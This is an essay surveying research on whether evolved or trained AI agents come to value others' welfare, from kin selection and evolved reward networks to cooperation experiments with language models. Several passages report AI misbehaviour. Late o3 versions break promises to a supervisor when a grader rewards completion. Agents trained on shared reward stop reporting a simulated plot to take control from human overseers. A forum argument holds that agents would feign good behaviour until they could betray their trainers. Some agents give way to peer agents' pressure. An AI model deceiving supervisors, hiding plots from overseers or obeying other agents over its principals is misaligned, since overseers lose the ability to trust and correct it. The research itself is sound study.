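Selection between groups happens when some groups grow faster than others. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in one and 20 in the other. Without altruism, every member would have 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 of its own and adds 5 offspring to its group, shared equally among all 100 members.

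| | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly altruistic group | 13 | 14 | 80% | 78.8% |
| Mostly selfish group | 10 | 11 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both groups together | 12.4 | 11.6 | 50% | 51.7% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more of them grows faster. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruistic, and the average selfish member in one that is 32 per cent altruistic. The difference, 0.36, serves as the relatedness. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, which exceeds the altruist's loss of 1. The gain lasts only if groups keep splitting and re-forming so that altruists are brought together again. Otherwise the losses within each group eventually outweigh it.

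Partner choice can favour generosity even when agents are not related or divided into groups. If agents can leave a bad partner for a better one, a generous agent attracts generous partners. Suppose, as before, that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to its partner. Two generous agents then earn 2 points each per round, or 20 each over ten rounds. An exploiter earns 3 in the first round, and then its partner leaves. Selection could favour a real liking for others if it is easier to keep up than a convincing imitation. But selection also favours better imitations, so the outcome depends on whether agents improve faster at detecting fakes than at faking.

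Selection may also favor concern for others that is conditional. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) built an agent that infers other players' preferences from their actions. It values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player cooperates in the same way. In an evolutionary competition, the agent beat simpler tit-for-tat-style strategies, and it sustained cooperation in a wider range of games.

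### Evolving a reward function

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, ran both loops with deep reinforcement learning agents. Each agent trained on its own points plus an extra term:

total reward = own points + u(recent rewards of all the players)

A neural network with two hidden units computed u, and its weights evolved. Its inputs were running totals of each player's rewards, which faded by 2.5 per cent a step, so an apple counted half as much after about 27 steps. The design did not specify whether the network should treat another player's apples as good, bad or irrelevant. In a second version, the inputs were the rewards the players expected to receive soon.

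The researchers kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play 1,000-step episodes of Cleanup or Harvest. In their version of Cleanup, each episode began with no apples and a river too dirty for any to grow, so some agent had to clean it before any could eat. An agent's fitness was a moving average of its apples minus its penalties. The extra term did not count towards fitness, so an agent could not succeed just by evolving a network that gave it high reward whatever it did. Successful agents passed on what they had learned as well as their reward networks, and mutations shifted the networks' weights by 0.1.

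Under random matching, any five agents could play together. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it measured how far an agent's score had fallen below the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at gathering would also have ranked as cooperative.

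Wang and colleagues also tried giving all five players in an episode the same reward network, drawn from a separate population of networks. They still selected each policy by its own player's score, but selected the reward network by the group's total score. The table compares the conditions for the version that uses past rewards.

| Matching | Reward network | Total reward of the group |
|---|---|---|
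| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One for each agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No better than random matching without a network |
| Assortative | One for each agent | Very high in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players | As high as with assortative matching |

The top row shows what selfish agents achieve. In Harvest, they get 400 apples by stripping the field as fast as they can. The second row matches what Hamilton's rule predicts when relatedness is zero. An agent whose reward network made it clean the river helped feed four random strangers, who then left more copies of their own networks than it did. Matching cooperators with one another prevented this, but only when the agents had reward networks. Without those networks, learning from their own rewards presumably kept drawing agents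 away from the river, whoever their partners were.

The successful shared networks performed as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand, and they differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank almost to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference, in which agents found it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from taking too much. The networks that used expected rewards did worse and were less stable, because they were of little use until agents had learned to predict their rewards well.

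The shared network's results are weaker evidence for the fourth view than they appear, because the researchers selected networks on the group's total score and so put collective welfare into the outer loop instead of the inner one. Selection still determined the form and size of the social term. The assortative condition comes closer to showing that selection on individual success can produce regard for others, since each agent's fitness was its own score. But it depended on matching agents by a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which agents outside a simulation seldom have. All the agents could also see one another's true rewards, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise and even deception in future work.

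### Rewards for shared genes

Kin selection can also be written directly into the reward, without running an outer loop. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent an artificial genotype, which is a list of numbers standing for genes. The similarity h of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists match. Each agent then trains on

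own reward + the sum of h × reward over all other agents

This is the weighted sum described earlier, with the similarity h as the welfare weight. Agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each gives the other's reward a weight of 3/4. If an agent gives up c in reward so that its partner gains B, its weighted sum rises when hB > c, as in Hamilton's rule.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the formula on 64 agents, one for every genotype of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played a prisoner's dilemma against every other. Agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes, so they had to learn from their rewards how to treat each one. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity exceeded c/B and to defect against the rest. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is 1/3, so an agent should cooperate with the 41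 opponents that share at least three of its genes and defect against the seven that share one or none. The other 15 share two, which puts them exactly at the threshold. Agents trained on their own rewards alone always defected.

In a second test, agents could not recognise one another, so they had to treat all their neighbours alike. They lived in eight communities, each with a single genotype. Cooperation was more common when there were fewer links between communities, as biologists expect of animals that stay near their birthplace.

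These results confirm that agents learn what the formula rewards, but they aren't evidence that selection would produce the formula, because no selection took place. The similarity measure also gives strangers more weight than Hamilton's relatedness does. Two random genotypes with two variants per gene match at about half their positions, so an agent counts an average stranger's reward at about half its value. In Hamilton's rule, an average stranger has a relatedness of 0, and selection would remove any tendency to help strangers that lowered the helper's own fitness.

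### From useful help to ultimate concern

Selection can favour helping behaviour without producing concern for others. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished evolutionary altruism from psychological altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's, so even bacteria can be altruistic in this sense. Psychological altruism requires an ultimate desire for another's good. Sober and Wilson argued that selection probably produced psychological altruism too, because such a desire makes help more reliable.

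The main case for this view is parental care. A parent whose only ultimate desires are for its own pleasure and freedom from pain has to notice that its child is hungry, feel bad about it, and believe that feeding the child will stop the bad feeling. A parent that ultimately wants its child to be well only has to notice the hunger. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the pleasure-seeking parent feeds its child on about 86 per cent of occasions and the other parent on 95 per cent. The pleasure-seeking parent might also find an easier way to feel better, such as walking out of earshot.

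Sober and Wilson added that evolution could easily have produced the caring parent. Any animal that has desires and can form beliefs about its child's condition already has what it needs to form desires about that condition, and the new desire should take little extra energy. They thought selection would most likely produce a parent with both selfish and caring motives, since such a parent has a second reason to act when one fails.

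The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the extra steps need not be unreliable. Sober and Wilson assumed that the selfish parent infers from experience that helping will make it feel better, and that this inference can go wrong. Evolution might instead have built in the belief so firmly that no evidence could change it. A parent that cannot help believing it will suffer unless it feeds its child would be as reliable as a loving one. Selection could also make the distress stronger. The argument from reliability then favours neither the altruistic parent nor the selfish one.

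In a reinforcement learning agent, the evolved reward corresponds to the parent's distress. Wang's agents received their latest extra reward as an input to their policies, so they had the information they would need to pursue that reward instead of the welfare of others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people similarly decide all the time, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, largely according to which feels better. If he is right, the indirect route fails as Sober and Wilson said, but evolution left people relying on it at least in part. Selection removes such failures only when they reduce the number of offspring enough to matter.

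### Byrnes's case against blind search

Byrnes believes that evolution gave people social drives, but he advises against looking for kind AI in the same way. He doubts that developers will build advanced AI by evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the source code of a learning program, and a human lifetime to the program's training. Engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code on purpose. A large part of the problem with evolutionary search is that its outer loop gets only one score from each trained agent, so searching over reward functions for a large model would need a very large number of full training runs.

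He also expects that such a search, even if someone paid for it, would miss human-like social instincts. Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but calculation, intimidation or a strict sense of hierarchy might also work, and a blind search keeps whatever works. Wang's results support him, since two similar games about apples produced different social preferences. The search could also produce motives worse than indifference. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection applies to AI, cites an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems have no reason to crave dominance because natural selection did not make them. Developers who imitated natural selection could no longer rely on that argument.

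His most serious objection is that even if the search succeeded, agents that evolved in a simulated society would have social feelings about the other agents in it, and not necessarily about people.

The best answer is that developers can guide the search. *The Selfish Machine* treats the difference between blind and guided selection as the most important contrast between biological evolution and the evolution of AI. Dog breeders selected for friendliness towards people by choosing which dogs had puppies, rather than waiting for friendliness to help dogs survive in the wild. A developer could likewise put simulated people among the partners, judge reward functions by how those people fare, and discard any that produce kindness only towards other AI systems. The selected reward function might also be easier to check than a trained policy, since Wang's reward networks were small enough for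 the researchers to read the preferences from the weights.

Guided selection could even help the approach Byrnes prefers. In *Two paths forward*, he proposes working out how human social drives operate, editing them, and installing the edited version in an AI system. He thinks compassion and pleasure in others' suffering come from separate circuits, so designers could strengthen the first and switch off the second. A search that only adjusted the strengths of known drives would have far fewer possibilities to test than one that started from nothing.

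This answer meets the objection about targets, but it still leaves much of the work to the designer, who must define success for the outer loop instead of writing the reward. That definition can go wrong in the same ways. If the developer keeps agents that seem kind to an evaluator, the search will favour agents that seem kind, whether or not they are. Selection also continues after the developer stops, with nobody choosing which traits to keep. Byrnes expects competition among AI systems in the world to create pressure to replace generous ones with ruthless and selfish ones.

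### Who falls inside the circle

Every mechanism that makes selection favour helping also limits who receives the help. Hamilton's rule gives a benefit to an unrelated stranger a weight of zero, and partner choice excludes anyone with nothing to offer. Sober and Wilson warned that selection between groups favours harming other groups as much as it favours kindness within a group. In the altruism example, members of the mostly altruistic group could have increased their share of the next generation just as well by destroying the other group's food.

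Rosseau and colleagues describe how social motives might look among artificial agents. Suppose that type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with type B and 60 per cent with type C, while B and C share only 20 per cent. When food is scarce, B and C may fight. Type A has a stake in both and might mediate between them. But if it expected them to wipe each other out, it might help one destroy the other, because saving one related type would bring it more reward than losing both.

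The group an animal evolves to care about need not match its actual relatives, because animals recognise their own kind by rough cues. Byrnes thinks people respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and soft touch. These cues reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about cases in between, such as flies. An AI system with similar drives might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the comfort of teddy bears.

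The choice of partners during selection has some influence on whose welfare agents come to value. In Wang's shared networks, the weights on individual co-players' rewards ended up positive but otherwise arbitrary. Any of the 50 agents might appear in the next episode, so there was little pressure to treat some differently from others. Varied partners can therefore keep an evolved preference from favouring particular agents, but selection in a population without people puts no pressure on how its agents would treat people.

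## The view that agents can learn to care apart from their reward

Designers or selection can put others' welfare into a reward function, but the trained agent may end up caring about different things. Supporters of a fifth view think that what an agent cares about depends on which of its responses the reward strengthened. Those responses can persist after the reward stops, and they can be directed at something the reward function leaves out. So an agent trained only on its own reward might come to care about others, and an agent trained on everyone's reward might not.

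### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained with it. His argument starts from the update rule, which strengthens whatever inside the network led to a rewarded action, whether or not the network represents the reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network responds to rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen those responses. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so a robot that wants a clean floor has a reason to leave the button alone.

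Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected people's ancestors for the number of their descendants, yet most people want food, friends and love more than they want as many children as possible. The mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent keeps trying every action. An agent that doesn't may never learn to seek the most rewarding outcome, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

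The same reasoning applies to the two agents in the field, where one gives food and its neighbour repays it. Each time a gift is repaid, training strengthens whatever in the giver's network led to the gift. That could be a response to the neighbour's hunger or a response to signs that this neighbour repays. As long as every hungry neighbour repays, both responses earn the same reward, so training on the giver's own reward favours neither.

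Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Weis's predictive agents, for example, chose their actions partly by predicting reward.

Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models raise a different problem. He had assumed that an agent would form its values before it learned about reward. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-focused agents more likely, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly wants the reward signal.

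In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that models can become more sensitive to what they think earns reward. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

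| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model like the late version might help others mainly when it believes a grader rewards helping. This result is the best evidence against applying Turner's argument unchanged to language models, although the test doesn't show whether such a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose.

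### Coins, keys and leftover goals

Researchers have shown in simple games that agents can learn a goal other than the one their designers rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

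Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

In another of Langosco's games, agents came to pursue a means as if it were the goal. They earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered their discounted return. If helping others always led to reward during training, an agent might similarly keep helping after it no longer did.

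But the agent may not have learned to care. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. An agent that learned to feed a yellow neighbour might also feed anything yellow. Training with neighbours of many colours would fix that mistake, because only hunger would then predict which gifts earn reward. But if some hungry neighbours gave nothing back, training the agent on its own reward would teach it to ignore them, because it would learn to track who gives back rather than who is hungry.

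Goals from early training can also survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained copies of each agent to find a second object, and tested all the agents on pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes absent from training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked those features.

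Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum is high enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably. Suppose the sum must reach 4 and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 2 points equally between red and cross, so red rises to 3 and cross only to 1. Diamond stays at 2, so the agent still values the old shape more than the new one.

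If concern for others persisted in the same way, an agent that acquired it under a shared reward could keep it through a later stage of individual reward. However, in the experiments where Brown and Young observed this persistence, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents never lost reward by pursuing the old one. Piche's language models, by contrast, lost cooperative habits that lowered their own reward. Early concern is therefore most likely to survive if acting on it rarely lowers the agent's reward in later training.

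### A proposal to train compassion by self-play

Participants on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, debated whether people could deliberately use self-play to produce such concern. One contributor proposed training agents with different goals and levels of intelligence to cooperate with their equals and be compassionate to the weak. As in AlphaStar's league, the agents would play one another and older versions of themselves, but the games would not be zero-sum. Agents would do better in some games by working together, and each agent's reward would include the rewards of others, even those with different goals. The contributor didn't expect people to control the resulting system, but hoped it would share the universe with them.

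A critic replied that the agents might value cooperation for itself, or might only want to maximise their own reward and cooperate as a means. Adding other agents' rewards to each agent's own wouldn't rule out the second possibility, since a capable agent could raise its score more easily by creating satisfied agents than by helping existing ones. The trainers could give the agents chances to betray one another and penalise those that did. But once the agents realised they were in training, they would behave well until they could safely betray the trainers.

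The proposer answered that the agents would act on heuristics that had earned reward earlier in training, rather than try to maximise their reward. Killing other agents would lower an agent's reward in every game, so the agents should learn early and firmly not to do it, much as people evolved to fear death. People had little direct evolutionary reason to help other species, yet many care about animals. Training that directly rewarded helping should produce more compassion than that, but the proposer expected it to be uneven, as it is when people care more about kittens than pigs because kittens are cuter.

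The critic then conceded that this training would be better than human evolution at producing altruism. The remaining worries included how to check what the agents had learned and whether they would extend it from simulated agents to people.

The proposer rebutted the claim that trained agents must care only about their scores, but did not show that agents would learn compassion. An agent could obey a simple rule like "Don't kill the other agents" while leaving the others hungry. Compassion towards a weaker agent also requires working out what that agent needs, which is harder to learn.

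The plan also depends on the agents acquiring good heuristics before they can recognise or manipulate their training. The proposer expected the agents' values to stay fixed once they could do so, but this would preserve bad heuristics as well as good ones. Language models may reach that point too soon, because they can learn about training from text before reinforcement learning begins.

### Shared reward and a habit of sacrifice

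In 2026, another LessWrong contributor proposed that training on shared reward could leave agents with a habit of sacrificing for one another that persists when each agent has its own score. Suppose five agents work on separate tasks, and each has a 0.1 chance of scoring 1 point. One agent can abandon its task to find information that raises the others' chances to 0.3.

| | Helper's expected score | Other four agents' combined score | Group total |
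|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One agent gives up its run | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If each agent trains on its own score, giving up the run lowers the helper's expected reward by 0.1, so training discourages it. If every agent receives the group's total, as in a team game at full team spirit, the same act raises the helper's expected reward by 0.7. Even modest help is enough, because the sacrifice raises the group's total as long as the other four each end up with a chance above 0.125.

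Shared reward encourages sacrifice only when the tasks are hard. If each of the five agents had a 0.9 chance of succeeding alone, the expected total would be 4.5. Giving up one run would lower it to 4 even if the other four were then certain to succeed. An agent trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks should therefore learn to finish the easy ones itself.

The contributor compared this to kin selection, with copies of a model in place of relatives. The habit could persist because the agent acts on what worked in training and doesn't recalculate who will receive the reward. Once training ends, no updates weaken the habit. If training continues on individual reward, each sacrifice lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1 points, a seventh of the advantage that built the habit, so simple policy-gradient updates with the same step size would weaken it slowly.

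An agent that persistently makes sacrifices for its teammates might still not care about them. It might have learned to estimate the group's total reward and raise it, to give way whenever a teammate could use its effort, or to respond to teammates' difficulties. Only the last of these would resemble care, and only if the agent tracked how its teammates fared and not just whether they were about to score.

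### What language models learn in teams

Shared reward can teach language models to help when the helper gets no individual reward for it. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four copies of a small model a private number. The team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. An agent that sent out its own number helped only its teammates, and the extra text slightly reduced the reward for success.

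Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when each agent earned reward only for its own correct list. More and more of the individually rewarded agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending. In a second task, where the agents searched a branching maze, reports from teammates helped each agent earn its own reward, and individual reward worked about as well as shared reward. The study supports the first half of the LessWrong hypothesis, but it didn't move agents from shared to individual reward, so it didn't test whether the habit persists.

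Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, came closer to testing the second half. They trained a language model to run small organisations in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Every word any of them wrote received credit for the organisation's result. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent early in training to about 60 per cent near the end.

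The researchers also tested versions of the model from different points in training in games it had not trained on. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In their stag hunt, the hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight players took part.

| Game | Step 50 of training | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, share contributed without punishment | 49% | 81% | 51% |

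Contributions fell to 31 per cent at step 150, then partly recovered. When players could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent throughout training. In the stag hunt, the share of players choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The players talked more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff from hunting alone, but not more about self-interest.

Another test resembled the LessWrong example more closely. A simulated crew of eight had enough air for six, so two had to leave and die for the others to survive. Enough of them left in every run up to step 190, but they already did so at the earliest stage tested. At step 200, too few left in time in 2 of the 30 runs, and the air ran out with six or seven crew members still aboard.

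These results count against the idea that shared reward produces a general habit of sacrifice. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional, and that it persisted when the rules enforced it or when it benefited the model within the episode. The model might still have a narrower habit of helping in tasks that resemble its work with teammates, but not in unfamiliar games. The comparisons between stages of a single training run also can't separate the effect of shared reward from the effect of more training.

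The model's growing helpfulness also did not extend to its human overseers. In a simulated plot to take control from a human committee, the agents never seized control, but they became much less likely to report the plot. At step 50, every run included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards, at most 7 per cent included any report to the inspector or the committee. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though their experiments don't test this explanation.

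### Why agents might give up their own scores

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents gave up their own task scores to help other agents. Observers have offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions about when an agent will do this.

| Explanation | Why the agent gives up its score | When it should do so more often |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-reward training | Helping the group earned reward in training | When it expects the group to gain a lot |
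| Following peers' instructions | Doing what other agents asked earned reward in training | When peers ask insistently, even if the group gains little |
| Reasoning about copies of itself | It expects its copies to choose as it does | When it believes its partners run the same model |
| A weak boundary between self and other | It treats its peers' goals as its own | When peers' messages fit into its work, whichever model wrote them |
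| Having little left to lose | It expects to fail anyway | When its own chance of success is low |

The case for shared-reward training is circumstantial. OpenAI has said that it trains groups of agents to work together and that it believes this training led to some unplanned collaboration, but it hasn't said whether the agents shared a reward.

The agents may have learned to follow their peers' instructions. This explanation requires only a common training arrangement, in which one agent assigns work to others and all of them receive credit for the final result. An agent trained this way can succeed by following instructions without knowing how its work helps. It would give up its score even for a pointless request if the request came in the right form. In their recorded reasoning, the agents sometimes weighed the benefit to the group and sometimes gave way to pressure from peers, so both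 explanations could be partly right.

In the example of the five agents, reasoning about copies doesn't lead to a simple rule of giving up, because if all five copies give up their runs, nobody is left to score. They do better if each gives up with a certain probability. Suppose that one volunteer is enough to raise each remaining agent's chance of scoring to 0.3, and that extra volunteers add nothing. The best probability is then about 26 per cent, which raises each agent's expected score from 0.1 to about 0.18. An agent could therefore adopt this policy out of self-interest, before it knew whether it would have to give up its own run.

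*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) provides some evidence on this explanation. Four language models played a repeated public goods game, and their cooperation differed significantly depending on whether they were told they were playing another AI agent or themselves. This explanation predicts more cooperation with copies, but the paper warns that such effects could raise or lower cooperation.

The boundary between agents may be weak because training updates a model, and the same model may produce the text of many agents. Nothing in training requires the model to distinguish sharply between its own work and a peer's. If another agent's message fits the task, the model may continue from it as if it were its own. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests a related mechanism, in which agents that describe themselves as members of a swarm start to behave like members and spread the description to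 others. It draws on *The Artificial Self*, which argues that a model's picture of itself affects what it does. If this is right, agents' language should become more collective over time, and the agents that use the most collective language should make the most sacrifices.

Zarov's results are some evidence against a weak boundary. As training went on, the model's agents more often attributed pieces of work to particular teammates. But they could have kept track of who did what and still treated everyone's goals as shared, as members of a close family often do.

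A commenter on *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposed instead that agents helped out of ordinary reciprocity, hoping for help in return. If so, an agent should stop helping once it has finished its own task or can no longer benefit. Some agents reportedly kept helping after finishing their tasks, which reciprocity alone doesn't explain well.

Having little left to lose can make an agent's sacrifice small, but it doesn't explain why the agent would make it. An agent with a 0.001 chance of success gives up almost nothing, so even a weak habit or a slight preference for its peers' success could be enough to motivate the sacrifice. But at least one agent gave up a score it still had a real chance of earning, after weighing the benefit to the group. This is closer to what the shared-reward hypothesis predicts, though an agent that adds up the group's expected points may still not care about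 the agents that receive them.

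## Whether agents help those who cannot repay them

An experimenter can test whether an agent helps only for points by removing every way that helping could earn it points. In such a test, the agent gives something up to help, the recipient can never return the help, no onlooker will remember it, and the agent and recipient share no reward. The five views make different predictions about whether the agent will still help.

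| View | Prediction for a recipient that cannot repay |
|---|---|
| Own-reward training leaves no room for care | Help stops once training includes such recipients, because each gift lowers the helper's return |
| Self-interest and the right partners are enough | Help stops, unless the agent mistakes the recipient for one that can repay or thinks others are watching |
| Others' welfare must be in the reward | Help continues towards everyone the training reward covered, up to a certain price |
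| Selection can produce social motives | Help continues towards recipients like those the agents evolved among |
| Agents can learn to care apart from reward | Help can outlast the reward that produced it, and fades slowly if later training discourages it |

The limit in the third row on how many points an agent should give up follows from the welfare weight. At a weight of 0.5, for example, an agent should give up at most 1.5 points to provide a meal worth 3 points to its neighbour. An agent that gives out of habit might give up the same number of points whatever the meal was worth.

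### Human text and helpfulness training

Most recent experiments on this question use language models, which may have learned to be helpful from human text. Developers also usually train these models to be helpful, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcing the answers that raters prefer. All of this normally happens before any training with other agents, so a language model's generosity is no evidence that self-play makes agents generous.

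These earlier influences can be strong. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, gave away 46.4 per cent on average, while people give about 28 per cent. When one word in the prompt described the player as selfish, the model gave 22.1 per cent. The researchers then found patterns of internal activity that differed between generous and selfish prompts, and altered them directly. Strengthening the generous pattern moved gifts towards an equal split, and reversing it moved them towards zero. In another game, the model chose how much money to entrust to another player. Strengthening the pattern raised that share from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and reversing it lowered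 the share to 2.8 per cent.

The model's giving therefore has an internal cause that carries over between games. But the most influential patterns were linked to words such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal", which describe a division of money rather than the recipient's needs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists fairness norms and self-image alongside altruism as possible reasons for giving in this game.

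Experiments on language models can still answer narrower questions, such as what an assistant will do for the powerless, how much it will give up to help them, and whether a particular kind of training changes this behavior.

### Cooperation with and without an incentive

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) had six language models play one another in four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, where two players name prices and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus. In the basic version, the players moved once and never met again. Other versions added an arrangement that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Depending on the version, players could play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, let a mediator move for them, or sign a contract to pay each other depending on what they did.

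The table rescales the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Version | Average payoff | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Partner's record, plus the records of its past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
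| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the single round, only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated with any regularity. When the models cooperated under the other arrangements, their written reasoning most often cited their own gain. On the second view, selfish agents would behave this way. But Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than choosing for themselves.

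The weak effect of reputation is a problem for the second view, whose defenders answer the objection about powerless recipients by saying that other agents may be watching. In these games, models shown a partner's record cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Onlookers like these would give an agent little reason to treat the powerless well.

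*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games with a known last round, after which nobody can repay or retaliate. People cooperate in that round about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last, as a player would if it cooperated only for future benefits.

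Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in the last round because they treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not apply end-of-game reasoning. In earlier rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. Its last-round cooperation could therefore be repayment for past favours instead. A recipient that had never been able to give anything would not receive such repayment.

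Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, removed past favours as a reason to help by fixing the partner's behaviour in advance. A model could answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger earned the team 1 point, of which the model received a set share. With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 40 per cent, helping left the model 0.05 points worse off than answering the question. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it stood to lose 0.05 and always helped when it stood to gain 0.05. Across all decisions in which helping lowered the model's own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 98 per cent, although both had correctly worked out which choice would earn them more points.

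Fable 5 was less generous when it had to play the whole game, including warning the other agent. It checked for danger 56 per cent of the time with no fee and 6 per cent of the time with a fee of 0.15. A model's willingness to help in one version of a game therefore poorly predicts what it will do in another.

### Paying when it helps nobody

Behaviour that looks generous can also have nothing to do with a recipient. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. An equal share of the 120-unit target was 20 units per player.

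When p is 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so each payment makes the payer poorer and benefits nobody. Four of the five models tested paid anyway, in games played by six copies of the same model. The table gives the average payment per player when p is 0. In the last column, the prompt used neutral wording and told players that only their own final cash mattered.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told that only its own cash matters |
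|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
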